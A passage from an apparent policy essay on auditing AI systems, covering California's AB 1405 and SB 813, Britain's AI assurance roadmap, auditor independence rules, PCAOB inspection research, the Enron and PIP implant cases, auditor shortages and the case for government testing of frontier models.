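Virginia has been more cautious. Its HB 797 only orders a study of an IVO system. The delay may let Virginia learn from California's criteria, but California will have little experience to share before 2028.

#### Britain's preference for qualified individuals

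*Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), counts 524 companies in "AI assurance", the British term for testing and auditing AI. Firms that specialise in independent assessment are a small part of this market. The ministry considered three ways to raise their quality, which the accountancy body ICAEW summarises in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025).

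One option was to approve individuals, through a professional qualification or a register. This would give clients evidence of an auditor's skills and give auditors a career path, but training companies would have to design the courses, and the ministry thought it might be too early for a regulated professional body. Another option was to certify particular processes, such as a method for bias audits. This would quickly make audits more consistent, but similar certificates in cybersecurity had proved slow and expensive enough to deter many firms. The last option was for UKAS to approve whole firms using international standards, but few of these standards exist.

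Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* reports that the ministry chose to begin with individuals and treated the other two as longer-term goals. This fits the experience of other industries, where certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, according to *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

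Personal qualifications can show that an auditor is competent, but they don't change what the auditor's employer wants, which seemed to matter more in the research on emissions tests.

The government website now labels the roadmap as published under the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, so its plans may change. Some of the work has gone ahead. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) announced in June that a consortium would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information that auditors need from clients. In August, the training and certification company PECB (2026) announced that UKAS had approved its certificates for individual ISO/IEC 42001 auditors. UKAS already approves firms too, at least for this standard.

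### Keeping auditors independent

An auditor that advises Fernhill on managing AI and then examines the result is assessing its own work. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore forbids certifiers from advising their clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name. A certifier may visit beforehand to settle the scope and check whether the client is ready, but it may not recommend specific solutions. This limits the "gap analyses" that some certifiers sell before the official audit.

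AB 1405 sets a slightly different limit. An auditor may not examine a system or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated, but its report must, where appropriate, describe measures that would reasonably fix each fault. Clients will welcome the advice, but if Fernhill adopts it, the same auditor may have to judge next year whether it worked. A certifier that also works under ISO/IEC 42006 will need to word its reports carefully to satisfy both sets of rules.

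An employee of Fernhill who was responsible for the software must wait 12 months before auditing it. An auditor may not look for a job with Fernhill during the audit but can accept one the day after it ends. An earlier draft of the bill would have made the auditor wait 12 months as well. The shorter restriction makes it easier to recruit auditors, but an auditor who hopes to work at Fernhill has a reason to be lenient.

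Both California laws allow a company to pay its own auditor. SB 813 lets an IVO charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. AB 1405 states that reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest. These rules prohibit a bonus for a pass, but auditors can still be tempted to go easy on a company in order to be hired again, which was much the larger temptation in the earlier calculations. SB 813 does require each IVO to report yearly on changes to its funding that affect its independence. The agency could make these reports much more useful by asking what share of an IVO's income comes from its largest client.

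AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's code and standards. The profession's rules are much more developed than anything in AI auditing, but they grew out of examining accounts.

### Inspecting finished audits

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators began examining the company, and a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then Andersen's clients had left and the firm had practically ceased to exist.

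When Enron went bankrupt, large American audit firms reviewed each other, and Deloitte published a favourable review of Andersen weeks later. In response to the scandals of this period, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise audit firms. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), the PCAOB does yearly inspections of firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and inspects smaller firms every three years.

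PCAOB inspectors select some of a firm's audits and read the files to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. Unlike the engineering colleges in Gujarat, they do not measure everything again. As the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte, a serious deficiency therefore means the auditor did too little work, not necessarily that the company's accounts were wrong.

#### Whether inspections improve audits

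Some governments have refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even those that audit companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) used these refusals to compare auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. The auditors open to inspection appeared to do better work. For example, they more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported weaknesses in a client's controls. This was true in countries with and without their own audit regulator. However, governments that keep inspectors out may differ from others in ways that also affect audits.

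Inspections may help clients that the inspectors never look at. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries. These companies were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. The quality of their audits improved after the auditor's first inspection, and the threat of inspection could explain only part of the improvement.

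Besides the accounts, American auditors often examine a company's internal controls, the checks it uses to keep the accounts accurate. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2015) found that when inspectors identified more faults in an audit firm's work on these controls, the firm began to report more clients with bad controls. Those clients' controls really were bad, so the auditors had not merely become more cautious. Fees also rose, presumably because the auditors were doing more work.

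DeFond and Lennox note two reasons why inspections might have achieved less. Inspectors do not choose audits at random, so correcting the faults they find might do little for the rest, and an auditor who charges more and reports more bad news risks dismissal. Checks are weaker still when auditors can predict them. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi examined the checks that large firms run on their own staff. The staff could often guess which audits the firm would review, and they concentrated their effort there. A supervisor of AI auditors should therefore pick at least some audits at random and not announce which ones until the work is finished.

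#### The fall in deficiencies

The share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency has recently fallen sharply at the "Big Four", the firms that audit most large American companies.

| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The firms may have improved. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the industry's view, credits them with meaningful progress. But a change in a regulator's leadership or attitude can produce the same numbers, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The post calculates that a drop as large as the one from 2024 to 2025 would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. It also notes that the board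 dated last year's four reports on the same day but spread this year's over nine weeks, which might mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings. The post calls this speculation, because the law keeps such challenges confidential.

The calculation rules out luck but not a change in which audits the inspectors chose. Suppose 40 per cent of a firm's difficult audits and 5 per cent of its easy ones have a serious deficiency. If inspectors choose 50 difficult audits, the expected deficiency rate is 40 per cent. If they choose 25 of each kind the next year, the expected rate drops to 22.5 per cent, although the firm's audits have not improved. An AI supervisor could avoid this ambiguity by publishing separate results for a random sample of audits.

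Inspectors are still finding faults elsewhere. Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, gives 2025 fault rates of 34 per cent for BDO and 33 per cent for Grant Thornton. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors also faulted 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they inspected. So the PCAOB has not become lenient towards everyone, although these figures cannot show whether it treats the most powerful firms more gently.

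The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is under pressure. It survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees it, has replaced nearly the whole board. Canadian Accountant reports cuts of 9 per cent to its budget and about 5 per cent to its staff. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) counts 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and says penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million.

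Neither California AI law requires the state to inspect finished audits routinely. AB 1405 does require auditors to keep the supporting documents for ten years, so an inspector could review them. In a short visit, an inspector could determine whether Fernhill's auditor drew its own sample, obtained the employers' original logs and calculated the ratios correctly.

### Complaints and suspension

Without routine inspections, California will depend on complaints. AB 1405 lets any person report an auditor's misconduct through the state's website, and the agency may then investigate. If the auditor is an accountant, the state's accountancy board investigates instead and reports back to the agency.

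Rejected applicants will seldom be able to complain, because the auditor gives its report to the auditee and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. New York's reliance on complaints failed for much the same reason. The auditor's employees know much more, and AB 1405 forbids auditors to silence them or punish them for reporting. But employees who report must be willing to accuse their employer, and doing so may well end their careers there.

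Even a punishment as heavy as removal from the register may not deter false passes if few are detected. If removal would cost an auditor $5 million in future fees and complaints expose 5 per cent of false passes, the expected loss from a false pass is $250,000. That is well below the $900,000 in fees that an honest report put at risk in the earlier example. Inspections that raised detection to 20 per cent would increase the expected loss to $1 million, making an honest report the better choice for the auditor.

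Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it written notice and a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. This is fair to an auditor that forgot to update its entry. It makes less sense for a false pass, because withdrawing the report does not give applicants back the jobs they lost. The law sets no fines, but it lets the agency refer violations to the attorney general.

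SB 813 lets the agency set the procedure for suspending IVOs but requires it to consider failure to follow appropriate standards, material misstatements in applications or reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. The list is sensible, but the yearly reports IVOs must submit cover their methods, governance and funding, not their audit results. An agency that reads only those reports would learn little about whether an IVO's findings are correct.

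Regulators may also hesitate to use their strongest punishment. Andersen's collapse reduced the five largest audit firms to four, and losing another would leave some multinational companies with hardly any choice of auditor. If three IVOs each served a third of the frontier developers, suspending one would leave its clients looking for a replacement. The supervisor needs smaller punishments that it can use often, such as fines, a ban on taking new clients, or a requirement to have every audit checked for a year.

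### What the certifier of the PIP implants had to check

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. For years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Under EU law, PIP needed a certificate from a notified body, and it hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV made eight announced visits to PIP and was satisfied each time. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted ordering staff to deceive TÜV. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants increased.

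Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices, because these would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. TÜV replied that PIP had deceived it too, and that TÜV's job was to examine PIP's quality system, not the implants.

In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. The body had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left it to each country's law whether patients could claim compensation from a careless notified body. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim a few months later, but accepted in another case in 2020 that such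 claims were possible in principle. French courts disagreed for years, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021.

Because the duty to investigate in this ruling begins with a warning sign, it is weakest against the companies that are best at hiding fraud from auditors who rely on documents. If Fernhill gave its certifier false test results with no obvious errors, a similar rule would not oblige the certifier to test the software or ask the employers for their logs.

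Legislators can write the checks that auditors must carry out into the law. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires auditors, called notified bodies, to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years. The EU AI Act partly does the same for biometric systems that need outside assessment, by requiring a notified body to run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the developer's.

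#### Auditors and audits in court

A duty to pay for careless work gives auditors a reason to be careful even if the supervisor is weak, but only if they can afford the damages. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to hold insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. The insurance is supposed to cover damage caused when a certifier overlooks a breach of ISO/IEC 42001, not faults in the client's products in general. A rejected applicant would still have to find a law that allows a claim against the certifier and prove that a better audit would have changed the outcome.

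If Fernhill is sued over harm caused by an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit of that system under a standard identified by the agency "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. Fernhill could use the audit to argue that it took reasonable care, but a court could still find that it did not. The final law contains no immunity and no presumption in Fernhill's favour, unlike the liability schemes in several earlier proposals. The audit does not have to come from an IVO, provided it followed the standard. A weak audit is therefore much less valuable to a careless company than it would be if it brought immunity, but companies also have less reason to volunteer.

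### The shortage of auditors

Strict supervision is easier when there are plenty of auditors to choose from. techUK counts over 12,000 people in AI assurance in Britain but describes a shortage of professionals who combine technical, legal and ethical skills with knowledge of an industry. The pool of auditors for frontier AI is even smaller.

Suppose 500 companies each need a yearly audit that takes 40 working days, and each auditor works 200 days a year. Together, the companies need 100 auditors. If a difficult exam leaves only 60, either 200 companies go without an audit or every audit shrinks to 24 days. Fees would also rise, and small firms would wait longest.

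The exam might still be worthwhile if, for example, auditors who pass it detect 90 per cent of faulty companies, while the larger group available without an exam would detect 70 per cent.

| Of every 100 faulty companies | Strict exam, 60 auditors | No exam, 100 auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 54 | 70 |
| Given a false pass | 6 | 30 |
| Not audited | 40 | 0 |

Without the exam, the larger group of auditors finds more faults but also issues five times as many false passes. That group is better if the main aim is to get faults repaired. But the smaller group may do less harm if a pass reduces a company's liability or persuades employers to stop asking questions, because a company that hasn't been audited has no misleading certificate to show.

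Strict approval standards can leave too few auditors, as happened with medical devices in the EU. The EU made its device auditors, called notified bodies, apply again under stricter rules adopted in 2017. When the rules took effect in May 2021, only about 20 had been approved, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. Manufacturers faced long queues, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028 because it feared shortages. Although the pandemic also slowed the approvals, the EU's experience shows that a government should check that it has enough approved auditors before it makes audits compulsory.

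A supervisor can make it easier for new auditors to enter the market if it watches them closely. It could, for example, give them a provisional licence for simple feature audits, check each of their first ten reports, and allow them to examine whole organisations only after a good record. This requires more inspectors at the start, but it lets the supervisor judge auditors by their work instead of their CVs. The register should also be cheap to run. AB 1405 limits registration fees to the reasonable cost of running the scheme, but if that cost were $5 million a year and only 100 auditors registered, each would owe $50,000. A large accounting firm could easily pay that, but it might put a two-person specialist firm out of business.

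### Tests that a government could do itself

Some assessments may be too sensitive for any private auditor. Testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon may require secret knowledge of how those weapons work, which a government has good reasons not to share with a company that needs clients. Government testers also don't depend on fees from the developers they test, and the law can give them the power to demand access. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a handful of frontier laboratories hardly needs a private industry of assessors, and this argument is strongest for tests of this kind.

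The usual objection to government audits is that AI companies can pay experts far more than a public agency can, so a government might have legal access to every model but too few people who know what to look for. Private audit firms can pay more than an agency, but much of that money would come from the companies they examine.

The PCAOB's troubles suggest that public auditors can face pressure from politicians, much as private auditors face pressure from clients. The PCAOB does not depend on the firms it inspects for repeat business, yet a new government could replace its leaders and cut its budget within about a year. A government that wants its country's AI companies to beat foreign rivals, or wants their models for its own military, may not welcome a finding that a model is too dangerous to release.

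Dividing the work would limit both problems. Public testers could handle weapons and other national security matters, while private auditors examine fairness, records and company procedures. The public testers could also repeat a random sample of the private audits. The public body would be harder to weaken quietly if a fixed levy funded it and its leaders served fixed terms. Its test results on weapons would have to stay largely secret, but it could publish how many models it tested, how many failed and whether developers released the failed models anyway.
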